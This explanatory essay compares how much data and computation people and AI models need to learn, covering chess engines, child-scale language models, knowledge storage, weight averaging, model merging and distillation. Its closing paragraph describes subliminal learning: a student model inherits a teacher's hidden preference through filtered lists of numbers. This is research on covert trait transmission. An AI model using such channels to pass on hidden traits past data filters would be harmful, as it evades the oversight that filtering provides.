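Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The squared term grows as v gets further from z. p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of the simulations that went to each move. The logarithmic term grows when the network gives a low probability to moves that had a large share of the simulations. This term let the network learn from every position, not only from the result of each game.

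AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Its developers used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to adjust the weights. After four hours it was stronger than the chess engine Stockfish. If the games accumulated steadily, it had played about 19 million by then.

The chess masters in Gobet and Campitelli's study had practised for 11,000 hours on average. Even if a master had spent all that time on ten-minute games, he would have played 66,000. AlphaZero played almost 300 times as many. This overstates how much more experience AlphaZero needed, because it was by then far stronger than a master and must have reached master level earlier. It also had to discover what people can read in a book, and it found the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

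Most of AlphaZero's speed came from the number of chips. Each chip took about 3.7 seconds to finish a game, so one chip alone would have needed about 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to play the first 19 million games. That is more hours than a typical master practises. Adding chips helped because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, which it cannot do with a heart operation.

The resulting skill was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and training the one for Go took another 21 million games and 34 hours. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

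### The words a child hears and the words a model reads

The difference in sample efficiency looks even larger for language. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives a higher figure for the years from one to five, assuming that a child hears 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day:

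4 years × 365 days × 8 hours × 3,600 words = 42 million words

That is more than 10 million words a year, but the disagreement is tiny compared with the amount of text that models use. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13.

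The model still gets through its text much faster than a person could. Companies train large models in weeks or months, while a person reading non-stop at 238 words a minute, the average speed for non-fiction, would need about 80,000 years to read 10 trillion words.

Much of that text covers things few children know, such as programming languages and the contents of legal documents, so the ratio of 100,000 overstates how much more text a model needs to learn the same things. A fairer comparison is to train the model on about as many words as a child hears, then test it on something children also learn.

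### Training on a child's share of words

In BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, participants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The official training text includes conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. In the first year, the winning models did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. Those tests concentrated on grammar and language understanding, so they did not measure most of the other knowledge Llama 2 had gained from its extra text.

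The most widely used grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical in each pair. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The scores below come from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

| Learner | Words in the training text | Correct on BLiMP |
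|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | not applicable | close to 90% |

On one test, GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words of training text than GPT-2 did with 100 million, because it was trained in a better way. GPT-2 learns only by predicting the next word, while GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

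Winning entries in 2025 hid easily predicted words less often, so more of the training went to difficult ones. Participants have also tried presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, but this has not consistently helped. Ordering texts by how each one affects the model's predictions has had a larger effect.

*A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* describes the best of these models as close to human in grammatical competence, but Bazin and colleagues argue that the average BLiMP score hides failures on rarer constructions. On a test of these constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words did not help. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that children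 can understand and produce basic questions by the age of two.

The word limits also make the models look more efficient than they are. A model can go through the same text many times, whereas a child hears each conversation once. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes, but ten passes through 100 million words still amount to a billion words of exposure. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the limits on total exposure in this year's competition. About a third of the text for the winning GPT-BERT entry came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from the much larger amount of text used to train that model.

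The simpler speech children hear does not seem to explain why they need so few words, at least if such speech would help a model in the same way it would help a child. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Children may learn more from each word because they can see what people are talking about and ask questions. Their brains may also be better prepared for language than a network that starts with random weights.

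### How often a model must see a fact

Researchers can count the bits in invented facts exactly, which is hard to do for grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person take about 48 bits, excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models on biographies that stated these facts in varied wording, and estimated how many bits the models had stored.

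Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per weight, compared with about one bit for models trained on each fact 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. It is also 14 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers.

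Filling a model to this capacity takes a thousand exposures to each fact, so a large model with room to spare might learn a single fact from fewer. But large collections of facts still take many exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, an online database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. People often remember something after a single exposure, as in Standing's picture experiments, although recognising a picture is easier than recalling a stranger's birthday.

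Junk text makes the problem worse. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li also cut the 20-fold loss to twofold by putting a special marker before the useful text. Much of the repetition therefore seems to be needed for learning which text is worth storing, just as a chess player must learn which patterns are worth remembering.

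Estimates of how much a model can store depend on the method. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how much more the strings could be compressed using the model. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which also used random data, found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a set of small models.

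Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store only about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens. A person who reads 238 words a minute and retains Landauer's two bits a second keeps one bit for every two words. Part of the difference comes from repetition in the training text, since the ten-thousandth article about a famous battle adds little to the first hundred. Morris and colleagues also found that once there is more text than a model can memorise, it stores less about particular passages and learns more about general patterns, which can be more useful.

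### Learning from one example in the context window

A language model can use a new fact after a single exposure if the fact is in its context window, the text that the model can read at once. A technician can paste in the manual for an unfamiliar machine and ask how to repair it. The model can process the manual in seconds, much faster than a person could read it. It can use the manual because training has already taught it English and a good deal about machines.

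But the weights do not change, so users have to supply the manual again in each new conversation. This matters less for knowledge that someone has already written down than for skill that comes from thousands of cases, because the records of those cases may not fit in the context window and people may not have worked out what the cases have in common. To put that skill into the weights, developers have to train the model further, which usually takes many more examples.

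### Comparing the computation

Counting arithmetic operations instead of examples allows a comparison between brains and computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compare a person with a future AI system that could take over all the work of AI researchers. They assume that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

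10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

For the AI system, Davidson and Houlden assume a training run of 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what one forecast expects the largest laboratory to manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that the trained system would do as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. Under these assumptions, the system needs four orders of magnitude more computation to learn than a person does. They call this a toy calculation and allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

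They then argue that human learning is itself far from the best possible. Their estimates of the possible improvements are in the table.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Data: much more experience for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Data: more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Data: better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
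| Algorithm: freedom from the brain's physical limits | 3 to 100 times |
| Algorithm: combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Algorithm: better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Coordination: communication between copies that is faster and more exact than language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high figures gives about 90 trillion, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden suspect that they have counted some gains twice, so they lower the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the gap between the AI system and a person brings the total room for improvement to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

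Communication between copies accounts for only a factor of 3 to 10 of this gain, or half to one order of magnitude. Even in this optimistic estimate, most of the gain comes from better data and learning algorithms. The communication factor also measures how much more a large team could achieve, whereas the others measure how efficiently one system could learn.

Davidson and Houlden say that these figures involve a fair amount of guesswork. The physical limits are real (a connection between neurons, for example, can respond only to what happens nearby), but nobody has measured how much they reduce learning. The total would also be far larger than any past improvement they could find. Their comparison is GPT-2, whose training became about a hundred times more efficient over three years.

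### Applying a language-model rule to the brain

The largest figure in the table, 100,000 times, comes from a rule for training language models. In a 2022 study often called the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind found that developers make the best use of a fixed amount of computation when they train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each weight.

Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's roughly 10^14 connections as weights and count each second of life as one data point. By this count, a person gets 10^9 data points in 30 years. The rule requires 2 × 10^15, which would take 63 million years to collect. If the rule applied to the brain, the brain would be far too large for the experience it gets, and a smaller network trained on more data could perform equally well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

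The size of that smaller network shows how unlikely this is. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each data point, so with 20 data points per weight it takes 120 × weights² operations. Reducing 10^24 FLOP by four and a half orders of magnitude leaves about 3 × 10^19:

120 × weights² = 3 × 10^19, so weights = 500 million

By this reasoning, a network with 500 million weights, trained on 10 billion data points, could match a human brain. The 2024 language model that Morris and colleagues mention has 16 times as many weights and was trained on 1,500 times as much data, yet it cannot replace a human researcher. A second of human experience surely contains more than one token, so the two kinds of data point are not equivalent, which is a reason not to apply the rule to the brain in this form.

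Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and their low figure for this item is only a factor of 10. Without the item, the product of the gains in the table would be 3 to 9 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14.

Even if the rule were right, it would save computation by using more examples. The smaller network would need ten times as many data points as a person gets in 30 years. Developers could accept that for chess or text, where examples are easy to get. In medicine or experimental science, each example may be a patient or a month of laboratory work, so the smaller network could take longer to train despite needing less computation.

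### What evolution contributed

All these comparisons treat a child as if learning began at birth. AlphaZero started with random weights, but a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution could be described as the main training, and each person's learning as fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related argument about grammar. The sentences a child hears are consistent with an unlimited number of grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. He concluded that inborn constraints must rule out most of the others. Bazin and colleagues find that the BabyLM results do not refute this argument, because models without such constraints still fall short when trained on only as many words as a child hears. A better model might succeed, so the results do not prove the argument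 either.

Evolution can't have trained the brain quite the way developers train a model. Davidson and Houlden point out that the human genome holds at most about a billion bits. Zheng and Meister's upper estimate for the information in the brain's connections is 500,000 times as large, so genes cannot set most connections one by one. But a small amount of inherited information could greatly reduce how much a brain has to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that the grammar of English takes fewer than 1,400 bits, and constraints that narrow the choice of grammars could easily fit in the genome.

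The objection weakens Davidson and Houlden's comparison. A brain may need only 10^24 FLOP to learn because it starts with the right structure. To match that, AI developers would have to find an equally good starting point, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to find it. They would not have to repeat evolution's blind search, but the example of the brain does not show how much less computation their own search could use.

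Evolution matters less when comparing what it takes to train one more expert. Each child inherits the results of evolution but still needs decades to learn, while a company can copy a trained model. If a company uses 10^28 FLOP for training and runs 10,000 copies, the training compute per copy is 10^24 FLOP, the same as a human lifetime of learning. If training takes only 100 times as much compute as a human lifetime, 100 copies are enough to reach that level, and if it takes a million times as much, a million copies are needed.

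## Copying a model and averaging what its copies learn

A company can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies because each extra copy takes little time to make. During training, each copy of a model reads different material, and the copies average the resulting changes to their weights. People cannot copy or combine their knowledge in these ways.

### Sending the file

To copy a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, a company has to send a file of 16 trillion bits. In their calculations of training time, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, assume three possible speeds for a link between data centres. The fastest is 400 billion bits a second:

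16 trillion bits / 400 billion bits per second = 40 seconds

Their slowest link, at 10 billion bits a second, would take about 27 minutes to send the file. Any computer that has the file can also pass it on. If every computer had its own fast link, the number of copies could double every 40 seconds, and one model could become 1,024 in under seven minutes. Each copy would still need enough chips to run on, and chips take far longer to build than the file takes to send.

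The new copy behaves like the old one. The Korean opinion piece *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (OhmyNews) points out, however, that the same weights can produce slightly different numerical results on different hardware and software. This may change a word in an answer now and then, but the copy still has everything the original learned.

Speech is incomparably slower. At two bits of knowledge per weight, the highest density Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, a trillion weights could hold two trillion bits. Someone speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 1,600 years to say them all, without stopping to sleep:

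2 trillion bits / 39 bits per second = 51 billion seconds

This calculation compares capacities and doesn't measure useful knowledge. A file of random weights takes the same 40 seconds to send but contains no knowledge. Someone who wants to know why a bridge is vibrating needs only a few sentences from an engineer, not everything the engineer knows.

### Averaging gradients

Copying a model passes on what it has already learned, and the copies can keep learning together by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose copies A and B have the same two weights, and each processes a different text. Each computes the gradient for its own text, which gives a change for each weight. They then average their changes, and both apply the result.

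| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change that A works out | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Change that B works out | -0.02 | +0.06 |
| Average | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Both copies afterwards | 0.51 | 0.23 |

A's second weight has changed because of a text that A never read. The copies are identical again, so they can repeat the process with the next two texts.

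A and B disagreed about the first weight. The OhmyNews author presents such conflicts as an obstacle to sharing, but they are routine in training. If the two texts are equally long, the average is what a single model would have worked out from both:

gradient for both texts = (gradient for A's text + gradient for B's text) / 2

Two copies that average after every step learn what one model would learn by reading both texts before each adjustment, in about half the time. But every copy has to wait for the slowest one, and a broken chip can stop them all.

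### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that copying and averaging may make digital systems much more intelligent than people. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he writes that digital chips use a lot of energy and manufacturers have to make them very precisely, but the same model can then run on any of them.

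An analog computer, which calculates with physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digits, could use far less energy than a digital one. But analog chips all differ slightly, and a network trained on one would come to depend on that chip's quirks. The network's weights would not work on another chip, so its knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation and thinks the brain works the same way.

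People can pass on what they know only through what they say and do. In Sana's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton explains that one person produces sentences and the listener works out how to change the connections in his own brain so that he would have said the same thing. Hinton considers this very inefficient. Digital copies of a model, by contrast, can start with the same weights, each learn a little from different data, and share the changes, so that every copy gains what the others have learned.

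Hinton often uses numbers to compare how much information people and copies of a model can share. The website Stellar Moments, summarizing one of his talks, gives about 100 bits for a sentence and a billion bits for an exchange between two copies, a ratio of ten million. The figure for a sentence is reasonable, since 20 words of five letters at one bit per letter make 100 bits. The figure for copies depends on the size of the model. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, puts the advantage in sharing information at "millions of times".

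Hinton accepts that this advantage requires much more power than a brain uses. In the Sana interview, he compares the megawatt or so that digital hardware might use for large language models with the brain's 30 watts, a ratio of about 33,000. A megawatt can serve many users at once, so the difference per conversation is smaller. Hinton spent his last couple of years at Google looking for a way to run such models on analog hardware but never made it work.

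Others have questioned whether analog knowledge is impossible to copy. *Hinton*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous user the gears to ascension (2023), suggests scanning the hardware and then training the copy to imitate the original, which might reproduce more than imitation alone would. A commenter on the post doubts that analog hardware would be useful, because the ability to copy a model may matter more than the energy saved. Nobody can yet scan a living brain in enough detail to copy what it knows, so Hinton's contrast between people and digital models holds for now.

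### How few bits the copies need to exchange

The ratio of ten million is much less secure because it counts every bit that copies exchange as knowledge, and most of those bits turn out to be unnecessary. Engineers can round the numbers in a gradient, leave some of them out, or let the copies train separately and exchange their changes only occasionally.

The best-known method of the second kind is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". All the copies start with the same weights, and each trains on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps. Each copy then calculates how its weights have changed since the last exchange. The system averages these changes and applies the result to the weights the copies last shared. It also adds some of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, which works much better here than plain averaging. Every copy starts the next round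 from the new weights.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight copies trained this way did as well as copies that averaged after every step, with 500 times less communication. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) gives results for a language model with 150 million weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

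| Training method | Amount of text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 1 share | 16.17 |
| Eight copies, averaging after every step | 8 shares | 13.68 |
| Eight copies, exchanging every 500 steps | 8 shares | 13.73 |

Averaging after every step improved perplexity by 2.49, and exchanging every 500 steps improved it by 2.44, or 98% as much. This supports Hinton's main point, because each copy got nearly the full benefit of text that the other seven had read. But it also shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of what they shared, because the copies gained almost the same knowledge from a five-hundredth of the traffic. Hinton's ratio of ten million would fall to 20,000 if the traffic fell by the same factor.

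Even 20,000 is probably too high, because the copies send far more data than the model can store. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps, and each copy sends 16 bits per weight after every step. Over the run, each copy sends 1.6 million bits per weight, but a trained weight can hold only about two bits of facts. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the total to 3,200 bits per weight, which is still 1,600 times what the weight can hold. Successive gradients repeat much of the same information and contain a lot of noise that later steps cancel out.

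Speech has the opposite bias, because the listener's background knowledge supplies much of the meaning. The 100 bits in a teacher's sentence can change a pupil's abilities far more than 100 bits of a gradient would change a model's.

### How rarely the copies can exchange

The copies need to exchange what they have learned frequently. Charles and colleagues trained models with between 35 million and 10 billion weights, mostly with an exchange every 30 steps, and measured each model's error in predicting text it had not seen in training. Training with eight copies gave an error 3.9% higher than ordinary training at 35 million weights, and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the error was slightly lower than in ordinary training once the models were large enough. The error rose when exchanges were less frequent, though less so in larger models.

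These comparisons understate the loss from exchanging rarely, because DiLoCo's use of momentum helps even a single copy. At 2.4 billion weights, a single DiLoCo copy had a lower error than ordinary training, and eight copies had an error about 1.5% higher than the single copy. The fairest measure of the loss from working apart is therefore 1.5% rather than 1.1%, still a small loss given how much less the copies communicate.

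Exchanging updates less often matters most when the copies are in different cities. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training needed a link of 126.5 billion bits a second for the chips to spend half their time computing. Exchanging updates only every 300 steps reduced that to 0.7 billion.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits a second. At 16 bits per weight, sending all the weights once over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds. Charles and colleagues estimate that one training step takes 0.8 seconds for a model with 10 billion weights, so exchanging all the weights after each step would leave the chips idle nearly all the time.

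With Decoupled DiLoCo, the method behind that run, the copies don't all have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the weights into 24 parts and exchanging one at each step. A coordinating program merges the versions it receives and sends the result back while the copies continue training. If one copy fails, the others keep training, and the failed copy gets the current weights when it returns.

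Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. When training eight copies of the model, the system did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures. With ordinary training, it did 58%, even when training could continue on fewer chips. In models with up to 9 billion weights, training with eight copies matched ordinary training on tests of text and images.

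In one experiment that shows what happens when the pooling becomes too loose, they trained eight copies on chips of different speeds and compared three rules for the coordinating program.

| When the program merges the copies | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|
| After all eight have reported | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one has reported | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one has reported, plus a short wait for others | 55.3 | 37.0 |

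Under the second rule, the program often merged only one copy at a time, and the image score fell by almost a third. A short wait restored the score. Averaging can still work when some copies are late or absent, as long as most of them contribute regularly.

The copies also have to start with the same weights, as Hinton says. Networks that start with different random weights can store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging them weight by weight would mix unrelated numbers. Copies that have trained separately for a long time have a similar problem.

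### What more copies add to a training run

Averaging lets a company finish a given amount of training sooner. In another experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues used four copies throughout and brought in 12 more for half of the computation, as a company might do with chips that are free at night. The total amounts of text and computation stayed the same. Training took 62% as long, which is almost exactly what one would expect if 16 copies work four times as fast as four:

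0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625

The extra copies saved time but barely changed the finished model's score on text, which was 60.7 with them and 60.6 without.

Hinton claims that averaging is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A single copy could learn just as much from the same text, but it might need centuries. Averaging let the copies read the text in months, a large practical advantage, but it did not increase how much the model learned from each page.

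Adding copies saves time only up to a point. If each copy reads the same amount per step and the total text is fixed, doubling the number of copies halves the number of adjustments to the weights. Charles and colleagues found that ordinary training soon gets worse as more text goes into each adjustment. DiLoCo can use considerably more text per adjustment before it gets worse, so it can use more copies at once, but with enough copies there would be too few adjustments to train the model well.

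Hinton's favourite illustration has a related problem. According to lecture notes in Daniliants' *Hinton*, he imagines 10,000 copies that each take a different course and then average their weights, so that every copy knows every course. In the example with two copies, averaging halved A's change to the first weight from 0.04 to 0.02. With 10,000 copies, averaging would shrink a change of 0.04 made by only one copy to 0.000004.

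Developers can compensate by making each adjustment larger, but only up to a point, because large adjustments make training unstable. Models also have to be trained on most facts many times before they store them reliably. The 10,000 copies could learn all the courses, but only by going through each course's material repeatedly, as one model studying all of them would. Something a single copy came across once would hardly affect the others.

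### Learning from use

All these results concern training, but a model's weights stay fixed while it answers customers' questions. An OhmyNews article quotes Hinton as saying that digital copies can share what they know instantly, as if one person in a group of 10,000 learned something and everyone else automatically knew it. The article objects that this misleads the public, because companies do most of the training before they release a new version.

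This is his most serious objection. If 10,000 hospitals used copies of the same model for a year, each copy could process thousands of cases, but every copy would still have the weights it started with. A doctor who saw the same cases would probably have improved.

A company could collect the records of those cases, with the patients' permission, train the model on them, and then send the new weights to every hospital within minutes. Averaging would speed up only the training. Before training, someone would have to remove the errors from the records and find out which treatments had worked, since a conversation about a treatment usually ends long before the patient recovers. Afterward, the company would have to check that the new version had not become worse at anything else.

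## Combining what separately trained models have learned

Copies of a model that exchange their changes every few hundred training steps stay similar. But suppose a company trains one copy on law and another on medicine, without exchanging changes, and then wants a single model that covers both subjects. It could train one model on all the texts, but that would repeat work already done, and it may not have the medical texts if a hospital did that part of the training. Methods that combine the two existing models need less computation, but they differ in how much they preserve and how similar the models have to be.

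### Adding up the changes in the weights

Merging combines the finished weights by arithmetic, with no further training. Most current methods build on *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which defines a "task vector" as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. It lists how far training moved each weight. To merge two models, engineers add both lists to the original:

merged = original + (law model - original) + (medicine model - original)

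Three weights are enough to show how this can succeed or fail.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.20 | -0.30 |
| Law model | 0.58 | 0.21 | -0.20 |
| Medicine model | 0.51 | 0.29 | -0.38 |
| Change from law | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Change from medicine | +0.01 | +0.09 | -0.08 |
| Merged model | 0.59 | 0.30 | -0.28 |

The merged model keeps the large law change to the first weight and the large medicine change to the second. On the third weight, the two changes nearly cancel. If both specialist models relied on that weight, the merged model may be worse at law than the law model and worse at medicine than the medicine model. Engineers call this interference, and they can measure it by testing the model on law before and after adding the medicine changes. If the score fell from 80% to 74%, for example, interference would account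 for the six-point loss.

Merging two models this way takes about four operations per weight. Training takes roughly six per weight for every token, so the merge takes less computation than training on one more token.

An older method, the model soup, averages the fine-tuned models instead of adding their changes. With two specialists, this halves each change, which is safer but weakens what each one learned. TIES, a method from 2023, tries to reduce interference by first discarding the smallest changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the sign whose changes have the larger total size. In the example, it would drop the changes of 0.01 and then medicine's change to the third weight, leaving only law's change to that weight.

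Adding together the weight changes from separately trained models works best when each set of changes affects only its own subject. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and identifies it as the main reason the method works. Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee it.

### Merging many models

Two large studies reach rather different conclusions about how much merging gains. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists from each of several base models, which had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Five specialists learned branches of mathematics, three learned sciences and one learned programming. Wang and colleagues then tested 10,866 merged models on text from these fields that the models had not seen. The average prediction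 error followed a simple formula, in which k is the number of specialists merged and b is a small correction:

error = floor + A / (k + b)

If we ignore b, a single specialist's error is A above the floor, and the error of five merged specialists is A/5 above it. Merging five therefore gives 80% of the largest possible improvement over a single specialist, and merging nine gives 89%. Larger base models had a lower floor, which helped however many specialists were merged.

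The error keeps falling because averaging cancels the accidental differences between specialists. But as in training, averaging also dilutes what each specialist learned, and with nine specialists only a ninth of each change remains. The merged model can therefore have a low average error across all nine fields and still be worse at geometry than the geometry specialist was.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged models that other people had already fine-tuned for their own purposes. They took 12 such versions of each of four base models, merged them in groups of 2 to 12, and ran 16 standard tests on the results. Only one merging method, task arithmetic, reliably beat the base model and every individual version, generally by less than one percentage point. TIES and more elaborate methods scored close to the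 base model.

The specialists in the larger study were all trained in the same way, on solutions written by the same teacher model, which probably made their changes easier to combine. The studies also measured different things, prediction error in one and correct answers in the other, and a lower prediction error does not always lead to more correct answers. A company that plans its specialists together should expect results closer to those of the favourable study than someone who merges whatever models are available would get. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that merged models keep the most of what their source models learned when those models are of similar size and their tasks are related.

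All of these models shared a base. To merge two models that started from different random weights, engineers first have to work out which neurons in one correspond to which in the other.

### Training one model to imitate the others

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights by training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can store the knowledge in its own way, so the two models can differ in design and size. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) distils reasoning from two large models using only the solutions they write, without their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning.

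The student learns more from each word if it has the teacher's probabilities as well as the word the teacher chose, because the probabilities show which other words were likely and which were unlikely. Comparing the two models' probabilities word by word requires a common vocabulary, which specialists made from one base model have automatically, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) points out.

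Training on the teacher's answers has a weakness. Once in use, the student has to continue from its own sentences, including its own mistakes, and the teacher's polished answers contain few examples of how to recover from them. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each word. Training reduces this quantity, where p is the student's probability for each possible next word and q is the teacher's:

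mismatch = sum of p × log(p / q) over all possible next words

Suppose only two words are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the mismatch is 0.22. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Several developers now combine specialists in this way. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into one model. The model learned each task from the matching specialist, for example mathematics from a mathematics specialist. DeepSeek reports that this practically avoids the losses that often come with merging. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists and a "see-saw effect" in merging, where improving one field may make another worse.

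Neither company published a full comparison of the two routes, but *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The study started with six specialists, trained from one shared model for tasks such as following instructions, interpreting images and reasoning. Long training had taken them much further from the shared model than the specialists in most earlier studies. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each method recovered.

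| Method | Average score | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model before combining | 70.10 | 0% |
| Averaging the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Distillation from the specialists' own answers | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Full method of Liang and colleagues | 73.57 | 97.0% |
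| Each specialist in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

Averaging the weights made the model slightly worse at general reasoning and at using software tools. Plain distillation also did poorly, recovering less than TIES. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the models' predictions differed. A student model has trouble learning from a teacher that favors words to which the student gives very little probability. The student's 32 most likely next words overlapped with a specialist's by only 69 to 86%, depending on the field.

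Their solution is to merge the models first and then distil. They average the weights of the shared model and all six specialists, which raises the overlap to between 75 and 88%. They then train the student on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the shared model did not. Every specialist has equal influence, however long its answers are, and a frozen copy of the merged model acts as an extra teacher to stop the student from drifting. The most successful method therefore combines merging and distillation, and it needs models with a shared origin because it starts by averaging weights.

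The method's inventors reported these results, and most of the tests are internal, so outsiders cannot check them. The full method gained only 3.5 points, and the specialists gained only 3.6. In a second experiment on public data, the method recovered 97.5% of the specialists' improvement, but an earlier method already recovered 94.1%.

The cost is modest compared with training a model from the beginning. The main stage used 164 updates of 256 new questions each. If the student's answers averaged about 3,000 tokens, as they did across the six fields before training, it wrote about 130 million tokens:

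164 × 256 × 3,000 = 126 million

Repeated questions add to that, and the teacher models also have to process every answer. The total is still a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a large model's original training. A company could afford to do this every few weeks, but not after every conversation.

Distillation can also cause losses that ordinary tests don't detect. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined distillation from teacher models trained to ignore misleading clues in their data. Many student models relied on those clues more than their teachers did. Students retained the protection best when they were similar in size to their teachers.

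### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove any answer that contains something other than numbers, train a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats much more often than before training.

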